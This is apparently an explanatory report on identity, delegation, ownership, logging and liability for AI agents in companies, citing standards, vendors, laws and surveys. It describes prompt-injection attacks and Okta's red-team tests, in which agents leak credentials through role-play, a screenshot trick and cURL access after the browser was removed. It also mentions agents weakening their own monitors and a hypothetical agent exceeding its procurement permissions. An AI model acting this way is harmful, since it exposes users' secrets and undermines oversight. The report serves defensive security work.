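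### What the log records

The example would leave entries like these:

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Authorization server | employee-417 authorized expense-agent to read receipts and write claims |
| 10:02 | Authorization server | expense-agent delegated reading receipts to receipt-agent |
| 10:03 | Expense service | receipt-agent, via expense-agent, for employee-417, read 40 receipts |
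| 10:05 | Expense service | expense-agent, for employee-417, wrote a claim for £1,240 |

The last two entries would name only the employee if the agent used a borrowed login, and only the account if it used a shared one. South says borrowed logins are the usual situation today, and expects delegation to fix this because the service can log both the employee and the agent.

If injected text in one of the receipts made the receipt agent return a total £400 too high, only the amount in the log would change. An investigator could see that the receipt agent read the receipts and start there, which is an advantage over a log that names only the employee. But the log wouldn't show which receipt caused the error, or whether the expense agent altered the figure later. To find that out, the investigator would need the text that passed between the agents.

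The logs in this example come from the server and the service, where the agents can't reach them. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends this arrangement because agents have weakened their own monitors. He also advises treating an agent's description of its actions as a claim, not as evidence.

Even an independent log is unreliable if an attacker has forged the tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack that NIST cites, in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and get into government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The expense agent could cause a smaller version of this problem because it handles the receipt agent's token before passing it on. It could use the token itself, and the log would name the receipt agent, unless the token works only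 with a key that the receipt agent holds.

Delegation also assumes that the agent works for one person at a time. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent has the officer's access to salary data, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. To be safe, it would have to use only the permissions that all the channel's members share, but no popular protocol supports this. With 20 people in the channel, the shared permissions might also be too few for the agent to be useful.

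### Narrowing a token without the server

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server at each step, which adds delay and makes the agents depend on that server. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the holder create a more restricted token without contacting the server.

A macaroon relies on a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes

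s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

To hand over a restricted copy, the expense agent adds a restriction such as "read receipts only" and computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction).

It passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The receipt agent can add a further restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove the first one, because that would require s₀, which it cannot derive from s₁. A service that knows K recomputes the codes in order and refuses the token if the last one doesn't match. The mathematics therefore guarantees that permissions can only shrink, whereas in token exchange this depends on the server's policy. Biscuits achieve a similar result with public-key signatures, which services can check without sharing the issuer's secret.

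But the issuer has no record of the copies, so if the employee withdraws her permission, no central list shows which agents hold tokens derived from it. South calls revocation in these systems a largely unsolved problem. The token is also a bearer token, so it doesn't by itself prove which agent is calling.

Token exchange makes revocation easier but not immediate. If the employee withdraws her permission at 10:03, the server can refuse further exchanges at once, but the receipt agent's token still works until 10:07 unless the service receives notice of the change. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol for sending such notices between systems in near real time. South also suggests limiting the number of times a token can be used, since a fast agent can do a lot before even a short-lived token expires. A token that permits 40 reads would suit the receipt agent, though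 the service would have to count them.

### The standards work by late 2026

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 consisted more of questions than of proposals. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether that information should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to link the agent to a human who approves its actions. They limited the project to agents inside companies and excluded external agents from untrusted sources.

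Most responses to the paper came with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, which reports on a talk by Galluzzo. NIST has since widened the project to include consumer uses, where a company may not control the agent that contacts it or know that it is an agent. The OpenID Foundation (2026) answered a separate NIST request for information, on the security of AI agents. Its community group pointed to a gap between the detailed access decisions people expect for agents and companies' still-maturing infrastructure.

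Fisher and Galluzzo's post followed in August, and NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have a distinct identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Booth and three co-authors concede that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. NIST plans to build demonstrations from commercial products and publish a practice guide. Until it does, companies can aim for the principles but have no tested design to copy.

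The concept paper and the white paper both start from existing standards. Several newer specifications fill gaps that the expense example makes visible:

| Specification | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | The employee's consent has to name the agent as well as the application |
| Transaction Tokens | The limits on a task have to reach every program in a chain of calls |
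| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | An outside application such as SAP Concur has to rely on the company's own sign-in system |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | A token from one organisation has to lead to a token from another, with the user's name intact |
| WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) | Programs need identities that work across several systems |
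| SCIM agent schema | The registry entry has to reach every application the agent uses |

Most of these were still IETF drafts when South's white paper appeared in October 2025. In August 2026, Fisher and Galluzzo described WIMSE and the identity assertion grant as emerging. The details may change after a company has built on them.

South lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a product from the identity company Okta among systems that treat agents as separate entities, but warns that these systems work together only to a limited extent. An agent that operates across several vendors' systems might need a different identity in each. Jadhav (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia added both features to its Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026. The platform combines software controls on a running agent with optional hardware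 monitoring.

Atsign, another vendor, described its design in a comment on NIST's August post. Each agent creates its own key on the machine where it runs, so nobody copies a secret from its owner. The agent receives a name under the person or role it works for. If that person is Alice, the log shows that her agent acted on her authority, and her server checks the agent's permission at every request. This is close to what the NIST post recommends, though the only evidence for how well it works is the company's own description.

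### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

Biometric Update reports that Galluzzo told the Authenticate 2026 conference that specialists disagree over whether agent standards should build on existing ones or start afresh, and that more of them favor building on existing ones. He and Fisher share that preference. They regard most of the failures they see, such as shared passwords and permanent keys, as old problems for which standards already exist.

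The simplest way to build on existing identity systems is to treat an agent as a workload, since it is a running program and SPIFFE can already prove which program is calling. South expects companies to start with an "enhanced service account", a workload identity with extra fields for the agent's model, provider and version. The white paper also describes an identity derived from the user's session, for agents that work directly for one person. Both fit the expense example, where the agent's name comes from SPIFFE and the employee's name comes from her sign-in.

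South's main objection to relying on workload identity alone concerns work across organisations. SPIRE can identify the expense agent because the company controls the machine and can inspect the process, but an airline that receives the agent's request has no such control or access. The two companies can exchange public keys and check each other's signatures, but a valid signature doesn't show how carefully the other company registered its agents or protected its servers. Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, argued in a comment on NIST's post that these hidden dependencies accumulate as agents from different organisations work together, and that agents therefore need a new architecture.

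That is a good argument against accepting every signed identity equally, but it doesn't show that a new format would help. An airline that cannot inspect the company's servers would still have to rely on somebody's statement about them. South's white paper describes a more radical model with the same problem, in which each agent manages its own keys and proves its identity directly to others. The agent no longer depends on a central issuer, but the airline can't tell from a key the agent generated for itself who will pay for a wrong booking. Somebody the airline already has reason to trust must connect the key to a person or company.

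Workload identity can also fail to distinguish between agents within a single company. SPIRE identifies processes, so if one process runs many agents, each with its own instructions and user, they all receive the same identity. Developers can run each agent in a separate process, or have the program that manages the agents issue each one a further identity. With the second option, the distinction between agents is only as reliable as that program.

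Other companies manage agents with methods designed for managing employees. SCIM was designed around staff joining, moving and leaving, and South recommends treating an agent as a "non-human employee" with a formal process for its departure. The comparison works for record-keeping, because a company that already removes former employees from 50 applications can use the same process for former agents.

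Methods for assessing the risk of human identities work less well for agents. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, tried to extend its risk framework for human identities to agents but ended up writing a separate one. An agent has no fixed location, may last for seconds or indefinitely, and can exist in thousands of copies. A bank that sees one customer sign in from two continents at once has good reason to suspect theft, but the same pattern may be normal for an agent. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that one agent may act for several parties within a single task, while identity systems designed for staff assume a human user.

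On balance, the evidence favours combining existing parts over inventing a new kind of identity. Workload identity would prove which program is calling, delegation would name its user, and a staff-style registry would manage the agent's life cycle. This combination is weakest between organisations. Some of the objections readers made to the August post would apply to any form of identity. One commenter wrote that permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission", and a better identifier would not change that.

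### When a changed agent is still the same agent

Whether the expense agent remains the same agent after its developers replace its model is partly a matter of choice, unlike whether an employee remains the same employee after learning a new skill. The choice affects security.

A company can attach an agent's identity to its job, so the agent stays "expense-agent" and keeps its permissions and log history whenever its model or instructions change. But the agent's original approval may no longer fit. For example, a reviewer may have approved an agent that could only read text, and a new model may let it run programs. Kantara calls this "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust and authorization stays the same.

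Alternatively, the company can attach the identity to an exact configuration. It computes a fingerprint of the model, instructions and tools, and gives the agent a new identity whenever the fingerprint changes. This rules out unnoticed changes to those parts, but even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions creates a new agent that needs fresh approval. People who approve dozens of trivial changes may stop reading them. If an outside provider hosts the model, the company cannot fingerprint the model itself and has to rely on the provider's published version name. The fingerprint also does not cover what the agent reads while working, which can change its behaviour as much as an edit to its instructions.

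A workable compromise is to keep the identifier stable and record a version with it. The registry would store each version's model, instructions and tools, and the token would contain the version number, much as South's enhanced service account does. The company could then require a new review when the model or the list of tools changes, and only log smaller edits. Which changes need a review is a judgement about risk that none of the standards above settles.

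Short-lived agents raise the opposite problem, since there can be too many to give each a full registry entry. If 1,000 employees each start 20 tasks a day and every task uses five agents, the company creates 100,000 agents a day. Nobody can review that many entries, and most of the agents would no longer exist by the time anyone looked.

The company can instead register the type of agent once, with its purpose, owner and permitted tools, and give each running copy a temporary identifier beneath it, such as spiffe://example.org/expense-agent/run-8841. Administrators can then tell the copies apart in the log and stop one or all of them. Each copy needs its own key, generated when it starts. If developers build a key into the template the copies are made from, every copy will share it and the log won't show which one acted, just as with a shared account.

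Under this arrangement, the review covers only the type of agent, so a copy that has just read an injected instruction has the same approved permissions as the other 99,999 copies. Fisher and Galluzzo add that short-lived agents are already common, but that not everyone who deploys them realises their credentials and permissions should be equally short-lived.

At the other extreme, South describes an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. A token tied to the session of the manager who started the agent would stop working when she signed out, so the agent needs a durable identity of its own. An attacker who took over that identity could use it across several systems for weeks, and cancelling one token would not stop them. A company that runs both kinds of agent needs a registry that can remove a short-lived copy within seconds of its task ending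 and keep a long-running agent's identity for a month, even if its model, instructions or manager changes.

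## Human owners: who answers for an agent

A separate identity lets an investigator trace a wrong payment to the expense agent, but a company cannot question or discipline a program. Somebody has to explain why the agent could make that payment and decide whether it keeps running. People usually say that this person "owns" the agent, but they use the same word for three other jobs:

| Role | In the expense example | What this person decides |
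|---|---|---|
| Builder | The developer who wrote the agent's instructions and connected its tools | How the agent works |
| User | The employee who wants her claim filed | What the agent should do today |
| Access approver | The administrator of the expense system | Whether the agent may read receipts and write claims |
| Accountable owner | The head of travel administration | Whether the company should run the agent at all, and with what access |

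One person may do all four jobs in a small firm. In a large one, the developer, the employee and the administrator may never have met, and each can do their job well while nobody looks at the whole arrangement.

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical case in which a team with a tight deadline launches an agent to handle purchase requests. The team runs it on an existing service account with broad procurement permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent had builders and users, and somebody had presumably approved the account's permissions for its earlier purpose, but nobody was responsible for asking whether an agent should have them.

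An accountable owner has to know what the agent can reach, including permissions it inherits from a template or a group. The owner must also be able to narrow that access when the agent's job changes, and to stop the agent. The owner must answer for the agent by explaining to a manager, an auditor or an injured customer why it existed and why it had the access it had. Someone who has to answer for an agent without that knowledge and those powers takes the blame for something they cannot control. Even an owner who has them may not be able to keep up with the agent as it works.

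### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft's system

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an identity service for agents, records several of these roles, but its terms are easy to misread. An "owner" is a technical administrator who sets up the agent and looks after its credentials. A "sponsor" is the person accountable for the agent's purpose and continued existence. A "manager" is the person directly above the agent in the organisation chart.

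| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required when someone creates an agent identity | No | Yes | No |
| Who can be one | A person or a program | A person or certain kinds of group | A person |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Request access | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the agent's user account |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable it | Yes | No | No |
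| Delete it | Yes, permanently | Yes, but others can restore it | No |

Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could enable agents. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page on a website that tracks changes to the documentation, shows that Microsoft corrected this in September 2026. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake has to ask an owner or an administrator to re-enable it.

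This asymmetry makes sense because stopping an agent may be urgent, whereas restarting one after an incident requires someone who can check that it is safe. But the rule may also make sponsors hesitate to stop an agent. Owners are optional, so some sponsors can ask only an administrator for a restart, and a sponsor who isn't sure whether tonight's payments depend on an agent may leave it running until morning.

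Sponsors also have less power to narrow an agent's access than to stop the agent. They cannot edit its settings, but they can let some of its access lapse. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes access packages, which are bundles of permissions that can have an end date. The sponsor is notified as that date approaches and can request an extension, which needs new approval, or do nothing and let the access end. This reverses the usual default, in which access continues until somebody removes it.

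Agents can also inherit permissions from the template used to create their identities, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. Under one of the two inheritance settings, any permission later granted to the blueprint passes to its agents automatically. Semperis, a security vendor, warns that auditing tools that overlook inherited permissions may miss part of what an agent can do. A sponsor who relies on such a tool could underestimate the agent's access.

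Microsoft's default also tends to merge the roles that its design separates. If a person creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that person becomes the sponsor. Microsoft exempts administrators so that they don't become responsible for every agent they set up. Simform, a software services company, points out that the default therefore makes an agent's creator accountable for it. The developer who built the expense agent would answer for it unless someone named the head of travel administration as sponsor.

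### From registration to retirement

A company can require an owner at registration by refusing to issue an agent an identity until the registry entry names a current employee. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a workshop paper by Kalyanasundaram from the identity vendor WSO2, treats this as one of two rules with no exceptions. The other is that every agent has a unique identity. A required field proves only that someone entered a name, so the company also has to ask the named person to accept the job. Otherwise, some owners will first hear of their agents after an incident.

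**Review.** An agent's access often starts out too broad. In a company post quoted by SC Media, an executive at Saviynt, another identity vendor, wrote that developers give an agent wide permissions to get it through testing and nobody remembers to narrow them. Companies traditionally review access every three or six months. If a permission becomes unnecessary at a random time and the next review removes it, the agent keeps it after that time for half the review interval on average, which is about 45 days with quarterly reviews and 91 days with half-yearly ones.

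Saviynt recommends letting owners review access at any time, which its product supports. This shortens the delay only if owners look, so a fixed review date is still useful for those who don't. An extra review makes sense whenever someone gives the agent a new tool or connection, since that is when its access changes most. Microsoft (2026) told customers in May that its periodic reviews of agents were still manual. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* has since listed a preview feature that lets administrators require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors for each agent.

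When a sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft's management guide says that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. This is practical because the directory usually shows who the manager is, but the manager may know nothing about the agent. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, unless a company sets up notifications, the transfer happens silently and the agent keeps its existing permissions.

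Simform disputes that the transfer is automatic, saying it happens only if the company has configured a task for it. Microsoft does list a task for transferring sponsorships to a manager, which would seem unnecessary if the transfer were always automatic. A company can check by removing a test account that sponsors a test agent. If Simform is right, an agent keeps its departed sponsor when no task is configured. If the management guide is right, the manager becomes the sponsor but isn't told.

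A sponsor's move within the company is easier to overlook than a departure, because the account stays active and the record still looks correct. Microsoft's notification tasks cover both. The notice is most useful if the new sponsor responds by checking each of the agent's permissions and removing those it no longer needs.

Retiring an agent means removing its identity, its tokens, its connections to other services, and any further agents it created. Deleting a blueprint in Microsoft's system removes all the agent identities made from it, and Microsoft allows 30 days to restore them. Partial shutdowns are riskier. Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365*, documentation for a product that audits agents, describes a "half-decommissioned" agent whose user account is disabled but whose identity is still active. Colleagues may think it has been retired because its mailbox and chat account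 are gone, but it can still obtain tokens and act.

### Why agents without owners keep their access

Many agents never had an accountable owner. Kalyanasundaram notes that service accounts, which companies often reuse for agents, have no designated owner and no expiry date. A Saviynt product manager told SC Media that companies typically skip the question of ownership because they want to move fast. Saviynt sells a remedy, so it has a reason to overstate how common the problem is.

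Other agents belong to a whole department. Microsoft lets a group act as sponsor and gives every member the sponsor's powers. A group remains in place when one member leaves, but each member can assume that a colleague is watching the agent. Naming one person, with the group as a backup, makes someone clearly responsible and keeps the agent covered if that person leaves.

Giving an agent its own identity can make it more likely to be abandoned. An agent that borrows an employee's login usually stops working when she leaves, because the company disables her account. An agent with a separate identity keeps working, which is normally an advantage, but somebody then has to decide what to do with it. Short-lived credentials don't force that decision, because a registered agent can keep renewing them, and in many systems its permission to do so has no end date.

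Administrators who find an unknown agent have little incentive to turn it off. If it supports an important process, that process will fail immediately and everyone will know who caused it, whereas the risk of leaving the agent on is invisible until an attacker finds the agent. A commentary in SC Media describes the same dilemma when an employee leaves, because switching off all of that person's agents may break something critical, while leaving them on may preserve access that nobody knows about.

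One option is to disable the agent reversibly and wait for complaints. This works quickly for an agent that runs every night, but a complaint about one that prepares the annual accounts may take 11 months to arrive. A preview policy listed by Entra Diff allows for this by waiting a year between disabling an agent and deleting it. The policy notifies the agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Administrators can name someone else to receive the notices if the owners have gone.

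An inactivity policy cannot catch an abandoned agent that is still active, though. An agent that reads a mailbox every night will never reach 60 days without activity, even if the last person who needed its output left two years ago. Only a rule that ends access unless a person renews it would catch that agent, and that rule will sometimes cut off agents people need. Microsoft warns against blocking all agent identities at once, because this could break existing agents and push teams towards less transparent kinds of account.

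### Tracing an action after the agent has ended

Suppose that one copy of the expense agent, run-8841, files a claim for £1,240 at 10:05 on a Thursday and ends a minute later. An auditor questions the claim the following Monday. She cannot examine the copy, so she depends on what the company recorded while it was running. SC Media's commentary recommends keeping enough to reconstruct an agent's whole life, including who created it, whether it started other agents and when it ended. For this claim, the auditor would need:

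| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which copy wrote the claim? | The expense service's log, with the identifier run-8841 |
| Who asked for it? | The authorization server's log, with the employee's number |
| What could this copy do, and who approved that? | The permissions in force on Thursday, and their approvals |
| What did it read and do? | Its inputs, tool calls and outputs |
| When did it start and end, and did it start other agents? | The log of the platform that ran it |
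| Who answered for it? | The registry's history of owners |

The auditor can connect these records only if they share identifiers. If the expense service logs just "expense-agent", and employees start 20,000 tasks a day, she can find the task that produced the claim only by comparing times and amounts. The registry also has to keep its old entries. If the head of travel administration handed the agent to a successor on Friday, a registry that shows only the current owner would give the auditor the wrong name.

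Microsoft's sign-in logs let investigators filter for agents, but its audit log records the creation of an agent identity as "Create service principal", after the more general type of software account on which agent identities are based. Someone searching for the word "agent" could therefore miss the event that shows who created the identity. Administrators can restore a deleted identity for only 30 days, so investigators who start later have to rely on logs the company has kept separately.

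Bradshaw recommends an evidence trail that includes prompts, inputs, outputs, approvals and tool calls, because none of these alone shows clearly what happened. A trail this detailed may include private messages, since the expense agent's inputs come from an employee's mailbox. The company therefore has to restrict who can read the trail and decide when to delete it.

Many companies cannot yet do any of this. The SC Media commentary cites a Cloud Security Alliance study in which more than two-thirds of respondents said they could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Even a complete trace may lead to several people. The employee is responsible if she asked for a false claim, and the developer is responsible if a coding error doubled the total. The owner has to explain why nobody had noticed the error or limited the size of claims the agent could file.

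### Legal liability and internal accountability

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on the "deployer" of an AI system. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body that uses the system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. For an agent at work, the deployer will usually be the company, not the employee who gives the agent its tasks.

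Under Article 26 of the Act, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to competent people and give them the support they need, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). They must also monitor the system and, if a risk arises, suspend its use and inform those concerned. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

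These duties will not cover every agent. The high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act include recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, while one that only files travel claims probably would not. Assigning oversight also does not necessarily create an accountable owner. A company could have one person watch the applicant-ranking agent and another decide whether to keep it.

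The duties do not yet apply. Companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed this shortly before that date. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to EU safety rules, have until 2 August 2028, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 26*, a page that reproduces the law.

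In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", under a state law reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was not foreseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. Injured parties still have to prove their case under existing rules, such as the general duty of ordinary care described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*.

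If a Californian company's agent follows instructions injected into an email and sends a supplier's payment to a criminal's account, the supplier may sue. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. It can argue that the criminal was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the attack, though the second argument is weak when security agencies have published warnings about prompt injection. The supplier could ask who approved the agent's access and when anyone last reviewed it. If the company could not answer, it would find it harder to show that it had taken ordinary care.

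The company would usually be legally liable in such a case, because employers generally answer for what their staff do at work and are better able to pay. Neither law makes a person liable merely because a registry names them as an agent's owner. The head of travel administration is accountable to her employer and may have to explain the loss, change the agent's access or give up responsibility for it, while the company compensates the supplier. Kalyanasundaram blurs this distinction between accountability and liability by calling the person or team accountable for an agent the "liable party". If companies use that term as a registry field, employees may think they are accepting a personal legal risk, which would make volunteers hard to find.

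Outside companies, there may be no employer to pay for the harm an agent causes and no registry to identify its owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) considers open financial markets where anyone can launch a trading agent and later deny responsibility for it. It proposes cryptographically linking an agent's actions to a human who has authorised them for a limited time, with collateral pledged in advance. The link could show who authorised the agent, and the collateral could cover some losses without a lawsuit, but a court would still have to decide who owed the rest.

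## The case for putting identity and access controls first

A company can try to make an agent safe by shaping its behaviour, for example by choosing a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. It can also limit what the agent can reach, which is the purpose of short-lived credentials, agent identities and accountable owners. Many security specialists want companies to put access controls in place first, because they consider limits on access more reliable than limits on behaviour.

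In NIST's August 2026 post, Fisher and Galluzzo argued that safeguards inside the model cannot yet handle agents' security problems alone, and that companies should build on the identity standards they already have. Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, told the Black Hat conference that each agent needs a distinct identity and permissions limited to its immediate task (IANS News, 2026). Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-control vendor Teleport, said the danger comes from the access people give AI rather than from the AI itself.

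### Why an access check is more dependable than a refusal

Guardrails are the training, instructions and filters that developers use to keep a model from doing harm. They are probabilistic, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and comply with it in another, depending on the wording and what came before.

Suppose an attacker sends the expense agent emails telling it to forward its user's correspondence to an outside address, and the model obeys one such email in 100. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is

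1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each malicious email had an independent one-in-100 chance of fooling an agent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 63 per cent for 100 emails and above 99.99 per cent for 1,000. The one-in-100 rate is invented, and real attempts are not independent. A model may become harder to fool after a few attempts, while an attacker may learn which wording works.

If an agent has only Gmail's read-only scope, an attacker who persuades the model to send an email will still fail, because Google's server checks the token and rejects the request regardless of what the conversation contained. Repeated attempts will fail for the same reason, unless the server has a flaw or the agent has some other way to send the message.

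The same reasoning applies to secrets. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), a report for the identity vendor Okta, points out that an agent cannot expose a secret it was never given. An unsigned SC Media article adds that once an agent holds a long-lived credential, the company relies on the model to make the right decision every time someone asks for that credential. If a proxy holds the credential instead, the model no longer makes that decision.

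Access limits also let a company work out the worst case in advance. An administrator can read a token's scope and list everything the agent could do with it, without knowing anything about the model. If developers replace the model, they have to test the new model's refusals, but the list stays the same.

Tightening either kind of limit makes an agent less useful. Strict guardrails block harmless requests, and SC Media acknowledges that an agent with very little access cannot do its job. The case for access limits therefore depends on finding permissions narrow enough to prevent serious harm but wide enough for the work.

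### Okta's tests of OpenClaw

SC Media's article relies on Kirk and Daly's tests of OpenClaw, which they describe in their report. OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform that launched in November 2025 and works with models from several developers. Its agents can read and write files, fetch web pages and, if the user allows it, run commands on the user's computer. Users often control them through a messaging service such as Telegram.

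The researchers tried social engineering (deceiving the agent as one might deceive a person) and both direct and indirect prompt injection. Three of their tests ended in these disclosures:

| Model | Situation | What the agent disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin-mistral:7b, which lacks the usual safeguards | The researchers asked it to fill in an enquiry form for an invented pie business | Its entire credential store, typed into the email field |
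| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The researchers told it to act as an IT helpdesk administrator | A Wi-Fi password, sent to the attacker through Telegram |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | An attacker had taken over the Telegram account of a user who had given the agent full access to a computer | An OAuth token, in a screenshot |

The pie test involved no attacker. The agent had been told in its instructions that it had a tool for managing credentials, and it entered email addresses, passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token into the form although nobody had asked for them.

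In the Sonnet 4.6 test, the researchers played the attacker and asked the agent to retrieve a token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent agreed and displayed the token in a window on the computer instead. The researchers then reset the agent, which erased its memory of what the window contained, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted a screenshot showing the token in the chat.

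Some agents refused suspicious requests. Those built on Claude models often noticed such requests, especially repeated ones, and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. One of them acknowledged that it had live credentials but refused to write code that would expose them. Another agent refused to explain how it stored a session token, then changed its mind when the researchers reminded it that the method was public. In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a Gmail account and immediately warned that its user should revoke it.

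These tests show that guardrails can fail, but not how often. Kirk and Daly don't report the number of trials or the success rates, so a reader cannot tell how many attempts the screenshot trick took. Kirk told IT Brew, in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, that an attacker has to work "long and slow", which suggests that the agents often resisted. The most striking disclosure came from a model built without safeguards, so it is weak evidence about models that have them. All the tests used a single platform. Okta also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells products for managing agents' identities.

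Okta also did not repeat the attacks on agents with restricted access, so the claim that restriction would have prevented the disclosures is an untested inference, though a sound one in most of these cases. For example, the agent could read the Wi-Fi password from Keychain, Apple's password store, only because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain items. A stricter setting would have required a check before the model could get the password.

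In another test, the researchers gave an agent no web browser, but it reached the test website anyway with cURL, a command-line program for transferring data. It could do this because its network connection was still open. To keep such an agent off a website, a company has to block the connection itself.

### How common the controls are

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has run three surveys on agents' identities and access. In each case a vendor paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports the one that examined identity most closely. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, sponsored it, and 228 IT and security professionals answered online in January 2026. One question asked how their organisation typically represents an agent's identity when the agent performs an action:

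| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174 per cent, so many respondents chose more than one answer. An organisation in the 36 per cent may give some agents their own identities and run others on a shared account. The shares are of organisations rather than agents, so they don't establish Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity.

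Postman, which sells tools for developing APIs, found a similar figure in a far larger survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. About a third of the companies had given each agent its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running in production* (2026). Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program, and about four in ten had not worked out how to handle agents' credentials and identities.

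Postman also compared companies by how carefully they plan their APIs. The most careful were more likely to keep a list of their agents, name an owner for each and give each an identity. Yet 43.2 per cent of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0 per cent of the least careful. The careful companies run many more agents, which may explain the difference. Companies also seem to adopt separate identities for some agents while letting the rest share credentials.

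Short-lived credentials appear to be less common than separate identities. In Baron's survey, 20 per cent of respondents said their organisation renewed agents' credentials continuously or at every use, and another 17 per cent said daily or weekly. A third did not know. In the survey of 285 professionals sponsored by Strata Identity in September and October 2025, 44 per cent used or planned to use static API keys for agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Delinea found that 99.7 per cent of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on the data AI tools may access, but 42 per cent had no automatic way to remove that access when a session ended (Help Net Security, *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 2026).

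The figures on ownership mostly concern departments. Baron's respondents named security (28 per cent), development (21 per cent) or IT (19 per cent) as primarily responsible for agents' access, and 9 per cent said no one clearly was. Even when a department is responsible, there may be no named person who answers for a particular agent.

Answers about tracing agents' actions depend heavily on the wording:

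| What respondents said they could do | Survey sponsor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's | Aembit | 32% |
| Trace an agent's action to its context or initiator | Aembit | 69% |
| Reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all environments | Strata Identity | 28% |

The often-repeated claim that more than two-thirds of organisations cannot clearly tell agents from people comes from the first row. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), dropped the word "very", and SC Media's commentary repeated the claim without it. The two-thirds includes people who can usually tell the difference, but not very clearly. The second row looks much less alarming, though 44 of its 69 percentage points came from people who only "somewhat" agreed.

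### What the surveys can show

These surveys give a rough idea of how common the controls are. If Baron's 228 respondents were a random sample, the 36 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about six points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because people who answer an online survey about agent security are not a random sample. Still, the Aembit and Postman surveys reached different groups and both found that about a third used dedicated identities, so most companies had probably not adopted them.

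Respondents can also report only what they know. In a third survey, sponsored by Token Security and answered by 418 professionals, 68 per cent expressed high confidence that they could see their organisation's agents, yet 82 per cent had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. These figures are not necessarily contradictory, although the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) treats them that way. A company that searches thoroughly will find more unknown agents and may then have good reason to feel confident. Still, the discoveries show that a respondent's answers may leave out many of the agents in use.

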